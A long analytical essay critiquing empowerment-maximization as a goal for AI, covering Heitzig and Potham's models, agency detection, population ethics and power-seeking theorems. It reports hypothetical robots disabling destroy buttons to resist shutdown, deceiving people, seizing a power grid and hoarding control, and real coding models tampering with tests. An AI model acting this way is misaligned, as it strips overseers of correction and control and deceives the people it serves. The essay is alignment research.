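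These figures assume a robot that cares only about her present power. One that also cared about her later power would ask more often, since she keeps the choice until the robot acts. In the model, the robot eventually obeys because it has committed to doing so. Without that commitment, it would seem to have a reason to keep putting off an irreversible order. Byrnes feared this behavior from an AI that always wants people to have more power later.

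The robot therefore needs to be able to make binding commitments, and the metric rewards it for making them. Suppose it can do task A or task B and has two buttons. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a woman who never presses the wrong one can get either task done, so she has 1 bit. If it does task A without asking, she has 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabeled and privately decides what each will do, she has to guess, and at ζ = 2 she has −1 bit. The robot therefore labels the buttons, without estimating which task she prefers. Heitzig and Potham suggest that if there are more tasks than buttons, it could sort her possible goals into groups and assign each group a button. They also expect it to follow social norms such as driving on the right, because ignoring them would cause collisions and make everyone's plans less reliable.

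A robot that divides resources between two people will usually split them equally. It does so if each extra unit adds no more power than the one before, but may not if power grows faster than resources. For example, if m units give a person m² bits of power and there is one unit to share, a robot with ξ = 1 gives it all to one person. With four units to share, it splits them equally. The objective penalizes unequal power, but it can still lead the robot to concentrate resources when an equal share would be too small to give either person much power.

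### Pausing and destroying the robot

In another model, a woman can attain more with the robot's help than without it. She might press a button that pauses the robot, which she can later reverse, or one that destroys it. The robot can disable either button. Heitzig and Potham find that it usually leaves the pause button working, because having the button adds to her power and a pause is temporary. It usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help.

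In their numerical example, she can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot active and 90 without it, and γ_r is 0.99. (The 2026 proof gives these numbers in bits, but its result follows only if they count goals, as they did in 2025.) The robot leaves the pause button working if her chance of pressing it at any step is below about 1 in 11.

The same formulas give less reassuring results with other numbers. If she could attain 1,000 goals with the robot and 100 without it, the threshold would be about 1 in 9,000. So a more helpful robot is harder to pause, which is a problem because a superintelligence could be very helpful. The destroy button is even harder to keep. In the original case, with a 1 in 20 chance of a pause at each step, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that she will use it is below about 1 in 1,200 per step.

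Heitzig and Potham do a similar calculation for a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she can otherwise attain about 100 goals, the robot will give her the pill only when her chance of taking it at any step is below one in a million. In all these cases, the robot grants an option most readily to someone who is unlikely to use it. This makes an off switch much less valuable, though it may be sensible for the pill.

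The button model also leaves out the main reason for having an off switch, which is that the machine may be malfunctioning or pursuing the wrong goal. In the model, the robot's help always increases the human's power, so pausing it would reduce that power, and the button's only benefit is giving her the choice. A robot with a mistaken model of her would make the same calculation and disable the button just as confidently.

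### False beliefs and spare switches

The objective can also reward deception. In an example by Heitzig and Potham, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a three in four chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person has a one in three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one in six chance. Each person therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.

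If both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. The robot can score higher by misleading each into believing that the other will refuse, so that both cooperate. At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from −3.3 to −1.8 bits.

The last troubling prediction is that the robot may gain more power than it gives. Suppose it opens a series of boxes for a person, each containing ten switches that control different parts of the world. Four have labels that people can read, and only the robot can read the other six. It hands over the four and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches she can't use would waste time. After 100 boxes she has 400 switches and the robot has 600. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot has no reason to use its switches at first, but that it will use them if the next box opens only after someone has operated them. A more realistic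 case is an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only it can understand.

### Whether higher human power excuses these effects

Heitzig and Potham reply that manipulation, refusing to be paused or destroyed, and growing inequality between people and AI occur only when they increase aggregate human power as measured by L. They conclude that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable. The first claim isn't strictly true of a soft maximizer, which sometimes picks actions that lower L. More importantly, the robot acts on its own estimate of L, which could be wrong.

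The reply is partly circular even if the estimate is correct. The metric can't show that an effect is harmless if it omits what is wrong with the effect, and its designers adopted soft maximization because they expected such omissions. In the cooperation game, the person who would have taken advantage of the other drops from certain success to a 75% chance, and both people lose the opportunity to decide with accurate information. They might well have agreed to cooperate if the robot had openly offered to enforce a deal. But if the deal and the lie led to equal power, the objective would give the robot no reason to prefer the deal. Heitzig and Potham suggest a separate penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. This would help, but the penalty has to be separate because higher aggregate power doesn't rule out deception.

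The reply is more convincing for the spare switches, because nobody has fewer than before. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether a robot's growing power is a problem if people's power grows too. But L contains no term for the robot's power, so the score is the same whether the robot holds six hundred switches or none. How many it holds would matter if someone stole the robot or its objective changed.

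They offer a possible remedy for this too. Designers could have the robot plan as if there were a small chance, at every step, that it would turn into an agent that minimizes human power. A large stock of switches would then be a liability, and a working destroy button would be worth more. This seems the most promising remedy in either paper, but neither calculates how large the assumed chance would have to be for the robot to leave the button alone.

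### Evidence so far

The only experiment in the two papers is a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person, who wants to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Heitzig and Potham present this as a proof of concept, and it shows that the equations can produce helpful behavior without any information about the person's goal.

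The experiment doesn't test what is new about the objective. It involved only one person, so there was nobody to share power with or deceive, and it had no pause button to disable. It also didn't compare the assistant with one that maximized channel capacity, which would also have had a reason to open the door. The 2026 paper contains only theory and leaves scalable methods and experiments to later work.

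In a 2026 comment on the EA Forum, Heitzig described a less formal version he had tried, a bot running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 whose instructions tell it to increase human power and explicitly not to maximize it. The bot could reason well about that purpose in hundreds of posts, but it often told people, contrary to its instructions, that it was trying to maximize human empowerment. Heitzig doubts that anyone can verify the safety of a system that has learned how to make decisions. He would prefer a hard-coded decision procedure that first rules out actions with more than a small risk of reducing human power, then ranks the rest by other standards. Because the bot doesn't compute the equations, its posts are weak evidence about them. They do suggest that describing soft maximization to a language model doesn't reliably produce it.

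### A middle ground with goal learning

Both papers start from the idea that an AI might be useful without knowing anyone's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham also propose a compromise with *assistance games*, a form of goal inference in which the AI starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns from her behavior. Under this compromise, the AI would begin by giving all her possible goals equal weight, then shift weight toward the ones her behavior makes more likely. It would mostly protect her options if it learned slowly and forgot quickly, and act more like an ordinary assistant if it did the reverse.

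This would reduce the problem of counting goals that nobody has, such as catching one of eight illnesses. But it could give the AI a reason to change what people want. Suppose a woman might want either of two things, one she can certainly get and one she has a 10% chance of getting. With equal weights and ζ = 2, her score is −0.99 bits. If the AI persuades her to care mostly about the easy goal, so that the weights become 90% and 10%, her score rises to −0.15 bits even though she can't do anything new. The original metric doesn't reward this, because its weights don't depend on what she wants.

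*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a critique on the forum site GreaterWrong, argues that this kind of difficulty affects most proposals for AI that helps people pursue their goals. Human goals are partly undetermined and open to influence, and it is very hard to distinguish advice from manipulation in a principled way. The purely goal-agnostic version avoids part of this objection because it doesn't depend on which goals a person has, but it still depends on a model of how she would pursue each one. An AI could improve her score by teaching her to choose well or by training her to follow its suggestions reliably, and the equations contain no term that distinguishes the two.

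Heitzig and Potham say the approach most needs thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make it fail. They want this to cover the whole system, including how engineers train the world model, how detailed that model is and who chooses the list of goals. Errors in any of these could lead to what they call "wishful thinking", in which the AI adopts a convenient but inaccurate picture of people and concludes that they already have plenty of power.

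## Who counts as an agent

Heitzig and Potham's formula covers only humans, and someone has to list them. An AI that served all agents would need a longer list, with a weight for each entry. Anything left off would be like the bystanders Yang and colleagues studied, who often lost control because the assistant's objective ignored them. Wrongly including something can also reduce the control of the agents that belong on the list.

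### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A firm counts as an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

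Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets where it meant to go only three times in four. Heading right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left 30%. The experimenter changes one part of the setup at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change:

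- If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse heads left.
- If the ice now usually sends the mouse the wrong way, it also heads left, in order to end up on the right.
- If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to the ice. It cared about its position only as a means.
- If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to the cheese too. It had been choosing for the sake of the effects.

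Given enough experiments like these, an algorithm can identify which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally, which people often don't do. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post about the work, co-author Tom Everitt said its main value was to clarify concepts and that having a practical algorithm was almost irrelevant.

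*Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds in its later abstract that the method works "given a set of variables". This matters for an AI that has to decide whom to serve. If the modeler leaves out a decision, the method labels that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. A coarser set of variables may also change whether the method finds an agent.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw its boundary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes three classes of information processing and places genuine agency only in the highest. The objection doesn't show that the boundaries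 are objective, but it does point to a practical problem. While a scientist can use whichever description predicts best, an AI that maximizes the empowerment of all agents would give control to different beings depending on which description it used.

### Animals, thermostats and countries

People pass Kenton and colleagues' test because they usually adapt when told that their actions now have different consequences. The mouse passes too, so animals should be included if agency is all that matters. By common estimates, there are more than a million ants for every person. If ants also qualify and each has one bit of empowerment, they would far outweigh humanity in an unweighted sum.

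Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning systems the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished system generally doesn't. Many AIs would therefore not count as agents, although an AI that could read about a change and adjust its behavior would seem to count for the same reason that people do.

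Firms and countries are harder to classify because their members are agents too. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which the group rationally pursues a goal, correctly predicts its behavior. In the paper's simulation, 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels.

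When the median vote decided, the model's error was 89% smaller than a baseline that assumed no change. Under a more complex system that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, it was 95% smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did 9% worse than the baseline. So the same people may form a collective agent under one voting system and not under another, though the last result could partly reflect how hard the model was to fit. If a list of agents included both a country and its citizens, the sum would count some of the citizens' control twice, and the country could drop off the list if it replaced its elections with a lottery.

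The same problem arises inside a single mind, which some theorists regard as a collection of smaller agents. Some learning systems have an "actor" that chooses actions a "critic" will rate highly, while the critic learns to predict the reward each action will bring. Together they pursue the reward, although neither part aims at it directly. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents in this system, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarser description with one agent is also accurate.

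In a trivial sense, everything is an agent, since a rock perfectly maximizes a goal that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that an agent's behavior respond to changes elsewhere. They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never respond to such changes can't form a nontrivial agent.

Kenton and colleagues' method can also find too few agents. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, an error the researchers hope to correct. Until they do, a user with a perfectly loyal assistant might not be listed as a separate agent.

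Even a perfect test for agency wouldn't determine whose control matters. A tobacco company adapts to far more than a newborn baby does, but most people would protect the baby's future options first. Future people can't be tested, and the AI's own actions will affect which of them exist.

### An AI in the sum

Suppose there are 1,000 independent switches, each with a lasting and visible effect. Fifty people can each operate 20 switches within the horizon, but they put a switch in the wrong position one time in ten. A single AI could operate all 1,000 without error. Each switch then adds 0.53 bits to a person's empowerment or 1 bit to the AI's.

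| Who controls the switches | People's total | AI's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control all of them | 531 bits | 0 bits | 531 bits |
| People and the AI control half each | 266 bits | 500 bits | 766 bits |
| The AI controls all of them | 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

An unweighted sum of empowerment is highest when the AI has every switch. The logarithm in the definition doesn't prevent this. Each independent switch doubles the number of reachable states, which adds one bit, so the score rises in proportion to the number of switches. An AI with 20 more switches than a person could reach about a million times as many states and would score 20 bits higher.

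Speed also favors the AI. If a person can make ten yes-or-no choices in ten seconds and an AI can make ten thousand, and every choice has a separate detectable effect, the person has 10 bits of empowerment and the AI has 10,000. The definition allows agents to be compared over the same number of seconds or the same number of steps, and using steps would remove this advantage.

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A theory that maximizes total happiness would have everyone sacrifice themselves to the monster. The AI with the switches is in some ways a worse case, because Nozick's monster enjoys what it receives and the AI might feel nothing. The AI needs only to be faster and more reliable than people to take priority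 over them.

Giving the AI a lower weight helps only up to a point. At a weight of 0.4, a switch counts for 0.4 if the AI controls it and 0.53 if a person who errs one time in ten does. But someone who errs one time in four gets only 0.19 bits from a switch, so the AI would take hers. The weight would have to be low enough to protect the least capable person, and lower still if AIs could get more bits from the same resources.

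Heitzig and Potham say their metric avoids domination by utility monsters because a person's capability to attain any one goal can't exceed 1. But this doesn't limit the number of goals, so a being with enough of them could still have an enormous score. Their inequality-averse formula gives stronger protection because extra power counts for less the more one has. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the AI would receive about 14 of the 1,000 switches if the formula included it. But 500 such AIs would receive more than 900 between them, because the formula protects individuals and not humanity as a group.

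Including very powerful agents by mistake is dangerous under a plain sum, but because this formula is averse to inequality, it is also vulnerable to very weak ones. Suppose 8 billion people have 17 bits each, and someone adds simple devices with 1 bit each. At ξ = 1, about 122,000 devices would contribute as much as all of humanity to the total that the AI tries to reduce. Giving one device another bit would count as much as giving 65,536 people another bit each.

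### Whether an AI's gain must be a human loss

In the switch example, people lose what the AI gains because the number of switches is fixed. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, an Oxford philosophy paper by Bales, considers whether this is true of power in general. It distinguishes *power-over*, the ability to get others to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from *power-to*, the ability to do a broad range of things.

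Power-over isn't always harmful. A good basketball coach has power over the team, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination", which always has a loser because someone must be dominated. People can gain power-to without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more, while the patients can do more because they are healthy.

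Empowerment mostly measures power-to, which is also mostly what the thesis of instrumental convergence is about. If AIs gain this kind of power, it doesn't follow that humans must lose power, because only domination by one party is always another's loss.

AIs could still disempower people while gaining power-to. They might take land, money or factories that people need. They might also seek control over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales argues that this motive is strongest in a "Goldilocks zone", where AIs are capable enough to control people but not so capable that human labour and resistance no longer matter. Even then, trade might serve them better than force. An AI outside this zone might still take resources, because it could want them even if people were neither useful nor threatening.

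Bales thinks severe losses are most plausible if AIs pursue long-term, large-scale goals without limit, though he leaves open whether they will have such goals. Maximizing the empowerment of all agents over a long horizon would give an AI such a goal by design. Bales assumes the AIs don't care about human flourishing, whereas this AI would give some weight to human control. But if it simply added up all agents' empowerment, it would still accept any human loss smaller than the gain to AIs.

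People could also lose something important without their scores falling. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. People could still live well and might have more options than they do today, but they would have almost no say in the future of civilization as a whole. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves open whether it would be a form of disempowerment if humans were still flourishing. Total empowerment would be very high, but no one could tell from the total how small the human share was.

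### Humans only, or AIs as well

The case for including AIs is that they may have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. If control is valuable because of what it does for the agent who has it, an impartial AI shouldn't ignore an agent just because it runs on silicon. Bales writes that human disenfranchisement "might be just, if the AI systems had moral status" and had more influence because there were more of them. But he distinguishes judging an existing society from deciding whether to create it. Even if AIs would deserve a large share of power once they existed, people could still have good reason not to create them.

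Heitzig and Potham include only humans in their sum, and they are strongly averse to inequality because their "main worry is human disempowerment". They want AI systems to "manage the power balance between humans and AI agents in a desirable way". An AI then gets power only if this helps people, so it can't justify taking control by citing its own empowerment score. This seems the safer choice while nobody can tell which AIs have moral status, because passing a test for agency is weak evidence of it. However, it would neglect any AIs that do have moral status, and it also leaves out animals.

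A list of humans would still need a definition of "human". Heitzig and Potham expect this to be difficult when an AI serves very large populations. Uploaded minds, which Cannell hopes for, would be an obvious example. If an upload counts as the person it came from, it has a strong claim to a place on the list. Because it is software, it is also easy to copy, and each copy might have the same claim.

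### Copies and new people

A plain sum of empowerment rewards an AI for creating more agents. If one AI can set 1,000 switches, an identical copy could set the same switches whenever the original left them alone. Measured this way, each has 1,000 bits of empowerment, so copying the AI doubles its contribution to the sum without adding any switches. It is also hard to count copies. Bales notes that it is unclear whether many AIs operating at once are separate systems or many instances of one. He can set that question aside, but an AI that adds up scores has to answer it. Kenton and colleagues' method would merge copies that had exactly the same goal, but it could count a thousand copies as a thousand agents if their goals differed slightly.

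Heitzig and Potham's rule has the opposite effect. They don't work out the following cases, but their formula implies the results in the last column when ξ = 1.

| Population | Plain sum | Average | Inequality-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two people with 2 bits each | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Three people with 2 bits each | 6 | 2 | 0.42 |
| A hundred people with 0.1 bits each | 10 | 0.1 | −6.54 |

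Adding a third person lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.42, although she has as much power as the others and takes nothing from them. Adding anyone whose power is limited also lowers the score, so an AI that followed this rule would have a reason to discourage births.

A death's effect on the score depends on whether the dead stay on the list. Suppose two people have 2 bits each and one dies. The score rises from 1.0 to 2 if she drops off the list but falls to −0.32 if she stays on it with 0 bits, so keeping the dead on the list gives the AI a reason to protect the living. But if possible people are also on the list, with 0 bits until they are born, the AI has a reason to bring about as many births as it can. Adding a third person to the original two by birth, for example, raises the score from −0.58 to 0.42 if that person then has 2 bits.

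Philosophers have debated similar problems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it can favor a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The plain sum likewise ranks the hundred people with almost no control above the three with 2 bits each. The *average view* avoids this result but counts adding a happy person as a loss if she is slightly less happy than average.

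The inequality-averse rule matches neither view, because it penalizes adding even someone with far more power than average. It is closer to minimizing a total of harms. Designers could divide the total in the formula by the number of people. Then one, two or three people with 2 bits each would all score 2. But adding an all-powerful person to the group of two would raise the score from 2 to 2.58, although one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires it to stay the same. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large applications but don't propose a solution.

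### What designers would have to specify

"Everyone's empowerment" isn't a single quantity until the designers have settled at least these questions:

- What puts something on the list: agency, the capacity to feel, being human, or a combination?
- Do groups and parts of minds count separately, and if so, how does the formula avoid counting the same control twice?
- How much does each entry count, and do fast and slow agents share a horizon in seconds or in steps?
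- When do copies, merged minds and uploads count as one agent?
- Do people stay on the list after they die, and do possible people join it before they exist?
- Who may change the answers? An AI that could edit the list itself could raise its score without giving anyone more control.

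## What a powerful optimiser would do with an empowerment score

Editing the list of agents is only one way to raise an empowerment score without giving anyone more control. Weak systems miss most of these shortcuts because they can do so little. The Lunar Lander copilot could only fire thrusters, so when empowerment was weighted too heavily, the worst it did was hover. A system far more capable than its designers could find plans they never considered, and a flaw that was harmless in a small experiment might then determine most of the system's behaviour.

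Four things could go wrong, and they need different remedies. The score might not measure real control. The system might take power for itself to raise the score. The system might look too far ahead or not far enough. Training might give it a different goal from the one its designers chose.

### Control that exists only in the score

An AI calculates a person's empowerment from a model of what she can do and perceive. If the AI gives her a panel of 100 switches, each of which lights up a different dot on a screen, she can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures. The panel alone gives her 100 bits of empowerment, whatever else is happening to her. The screen could also show a city that grows when she tells it to. In an online discussion about making agency the goal of a superintelligence, one commenter worried that the system would produce a "facsimile of agency for others" that amounted to "pictures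 of agency".

The usual reply is to measure her influence on the world instead of on her perceptions. That rules out the imaginary city but not a hundred real lamps. Switching on a lamp changes the world, and that change counts as much as any other bit of influence unless the designers decide which changes matter.

Approximating empowerment adds further errors. Du and colleagues used a proxy, the variance of simulated end points (their average squared distance from the mean). It reproduced the main features of the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, including a peak when the pendulum is upright. They attributed the proxy's rare failures in the grid experiment to the assistant occasionally blocking the person's goal.

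As they acknowledged, uneven random disturbances can distort the proxy, and the error can be large. Suppose a pilot can steer to a spot 10 meters left or right of center in calm air. If half the simulated flights end at each spot, the variance is 100. In a storm that blows the craft 30 meters to one side or the other, whatever the pilot does, the variance is 900. The pilot has 1 bit of empowerment in calm air and none in the storm, but the proxy is nine times as high in the storm. A copilot can't cause a storm, but a system that could make the steering erratic would score higher for doing so.

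A defender can fairly blame the proxy rather than empowerment, since the storm does not raise channel capacity. But exact channel capacity can't feasibly be computed for anything as large as a city, so a superintelligence would also need an approximation, and its designers might not know where it fails.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Its *extremal* form concerns how hard a system searches. Suppose 1 in 10,000 plans exploits a flaw in the score and gets a far higher rating than any plan that doesn't. A system that compares 100 plans will pick one of these plans about 1% of the time, and its designers will probably conclude that the score works. If the system compares 100,000 plans instead, it will pick one more than 99.99% of the time, even though the score hasn't changed.

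The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the general argument in an essay on who should control the future. A slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one in familiar cases, but extreme optimization searches a much larger range of cases, where the two no longer agree. We should then expect the best possible outcome by the wrong goal to be about as good as one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

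This argument would support what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the fragility of value. He thinks losing a single part of what people care about could ruin the future. For example, people who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever, and people who didn't care about reality might live in machines that feed them illusions. A flourishing civilization might contain nobody who was conscious.

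Empowerment handles one of these cases well. Someone who replays the same experience forever has no choices, so she scores 0 bits. But the illusion machine scores very well if the measure is based on perceptions. Unless the designers restrict the formula to conscious beings, the unconscious civilization could score highest, because the formula applies to anything that senses and acts.

Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why the two goals diverge. He also notes that it applies to people. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian, who wants to prevent suffering, agree about most everyday matters, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Carlsmith still thinks that many people with such power would bring about a far better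 outcome than a random one, which is some reason to doubt that every small error is fatal. The argument also overreaches when applied to human empowerment, because a world that maximized human empowerment would at least contain living people with a great many abilities, which almost no random arrangement of matter does.

When another forum user doubted that empowerment would survive heavy optimization, Cannell replied that simple objectives can, and gave the example of diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from pictures. He also argued that empowerment is by definition the best stand-in for an unknown goal, because agents with different goals converge on it as they optimize harder. By contrast, an AI that maximized a crude measure of happiness might breed docile, blissful people, and one that maximized a share price might cause hyperinflation. He accepted that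 in practice people could only use approximations of empowerment, and that some of these might be exploitable.

The example of diffusion models is weak. Training adjusts the model to fit a fixed set of pictures, and the model can't change the pictures or how the program calculates its errors. A system that acts in the world can change the people it measures and the instruments it measures them with. The argument from convergence is better, but it is open to Byrnes's objection that it covers only the means to people's goals, not the goals themselves.

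### Power gathered on the way

An AI that maximises human empowerment could take control away from people even if it measured empowerment perfectly. For example, suppose blackouts reduce each city resident's empowerment by 2 bits, and having a say in how the power grid is run adds 1 bit. If the AI could end the blackouts by taking over the grid, it would do so and keep control of it.

Cannell replies that truly empowering people includes giving them power over the AI. The calculation already includes that power, as the 1 bit, and it isn't enough. It would be enough if people valued their say over the AI more than what the AI's competence adds, but that becomes less likely as the AI gets better at running things. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot usually disables its destroy button for much the same reason.

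Instrumental convergence suggests that a capable system would gather power whatever its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give this idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. They define its power in state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onward, discounted by γ at each step. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

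If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 0.67 on average, and one that can choose the best of nine gets 0.9. Turner and colleagues say their measure gives intuitive answers in some cases where empowerment does not.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one set of options contains a copy of another, the larger set gives at least as much POWER under most reward functions. Under some further conditions, moving toward the larger set is also optimal for most reward functions. The proof relies on the fact that swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favors the smaller set into one that favors the larger. The result applies to shutdown because shutdown is usually a single state with no exit. If a very patient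 agent can settle in any of ten states, including shutdown, and each state has a different reward, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the ways to assign those rewards. Likewise, in Pac-Man, most reward functions give a patient player a reason to avoid the ghosts.

The theorems cover agents that behave optimally and see everything in a finite world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

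In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that showing power is useful for many goals leaves a large gap in the argument for catastrophe. The argument must also show that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

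Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had chosen among them. A person who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling a good person's values would favor something other than helping. That doesn't make a good person likely to harm her. He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favor going to Dreamland. Either a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, in which case counting states doesn't predict what it will do, or it would go there willingly, in which case designers have an easy way to make it safe.

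Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that AI systems in general will disempower people. We can also learn little from them about a system that maximizes human empowerment, because its designers chose that particular goal. But his bank example is less reassuring for such a system. He leaves the money alone because he cares about several things, whereas a system that maximizes a single score has no other goal to weigh against that score, so whether it takes over the grid depends on what the score includes.

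An older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad describes, divides the universe into regions and shows that an agent will strip resources from any region it is indifferent to if it can use them elsewhere. It will do the same to a region it values if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and notes that designers could give the human region a high weight. A human-empowerment score gives weight to human control, but none to wild animals or a beautiful coastline except where they affect what people can do, so a powerful maximizer would treat them as raw material.

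### How far ahead to look

The horizon is a parameter in the empowerment formula, and it determines which harms a powerful system takes into account. A loan might raise a woman's empowerment from 10 bits to 12 for two years, then leave her bankrupt with 4. An AI that looks two years ahead would recommend the loan, and greater capability would only make it better at finding such loans.

A longer horizon solves this problem but creates others. One is that the AI may sacrifice a person's present power for more power later. Heitzig and Potham's formula discourages this by penalizing power that is uneven over time, but how strongly depends on the AI's discount factor. Suppose a woman has 2 bits of power and could have 2.1 permanently if she first spent some time with 0. With the formula's inequality settings at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the plan scores higher than leaving her alone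 if she spends at most two steps at 0. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit is 22 steps.

Another problem is that the AI has to predict the distant future. At a discount factor of 0.99 per year, about 60% of the total weight falls more than 50 years ahead. If a forecast has a 95% chance of staying accurate through each year, it has only an 8% chance of surviving that long. Searching harder makes this worse, because the plan with the best forecast is often one whose forecast is too optimistic. Among a thousand equally good plans whose forecasts are typically off by 2 bits, the one that looks best will look about 6.5 bits better than it is. (This assumes independent errors with a normal distribution.)

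A longer planning horizon also strengthens the incentive to avoid shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' framework, an agent that maximizes only its next reward does not generally prefer paths that lead to more options. Their shutdown results concern agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Designers who lengthen the horizon to protect the borrower may therefore get a system that is harder to switch off.

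The best reply is that an AI can revise its plans, but this only works for choices that someone can reverse. A bad forecast about 2080 does little damage if the AI checks it every year and changes course, and people can correct a discount factor that turns out badly. Neither helps once the AI has dammed the river or replaced the people who would have corrected it, and a maximizer with a long horizon would make such irreversible choices whenever its forecast favored them.

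### A goal that training gets wrong

The failures described so far would occur in a system that pursues the objective its designers wrote down, but training may not produce such a system. Thorstad distinguishes what a system is rewarded for during training from what it learns to aim at. A system can earn the reward by aiming at something else that correlates with the reward during training.

Heitzig and Potham's robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside. It used a table of values for each situation, so it had little room for a goal of its own. But a large neural network trained in thousands of such rooms could learn to value human empowerment, open doors, keys, or its own ability to get anywhere. These goals would produce much the same behavior in training, but different behavior when a person wanted to keep her door locked or when helping her meant giving up the key for good.

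One especially likely mistake is for the system to learn to increase its own empowerment instead of the person's. A helper that can do more can usually give more help, so its control and the person's would rise together in most training tasks.

Current models show milder versions of the problem. In 2025, developers and outside testers reported that leading coding models sometimes passed tests by tampering with them or by writing code that handled only the tested cases. Their training had rewarded passing tests, which code can do without working properly. In 2026, Heitzig's bot often described itself as maximizing human empowerment, although its instructions told it not to maximize. Both cases are evidence that a reward or an instruction doesn't reliably produce the aim people had in mind, though neither proves that a model has a stable hidden goal.

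A wrongly learned goal needn't be worse than the intended one. Thorstad cites evidence that existing models can reproduce many human moral judgments, and he argues that nobody should assume more advanced systems will lack moral motivation. A system that absorbed some decency from human writing might leave the coastline alone when one that maximized the empowerment score would not. But that would be good luck, and designers could not easily distinguish such a system from one that behaves well only while it is weak.

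Designers could avoid relying on a learned goal by having a planner calculate the score explicitly, as Heitzig and Potham propose. This is the best available solution because people can read the equations. The planner would still need learned models of the world and of human behavior, and an error in those models can have the same effect as a wrong goal. For example, if the model represents people as unable to decide anything for themselves, the planner will decide for them even if the formula is correct.

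### What soft maximization limits

Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximization partly to protect against Goodhart's law. They also wanted the robot to improve its model of the world by sometimes trying lower-scoring actions. A higher value of the parameter β_r makes the robot favor higher-scoring actions more strongly.

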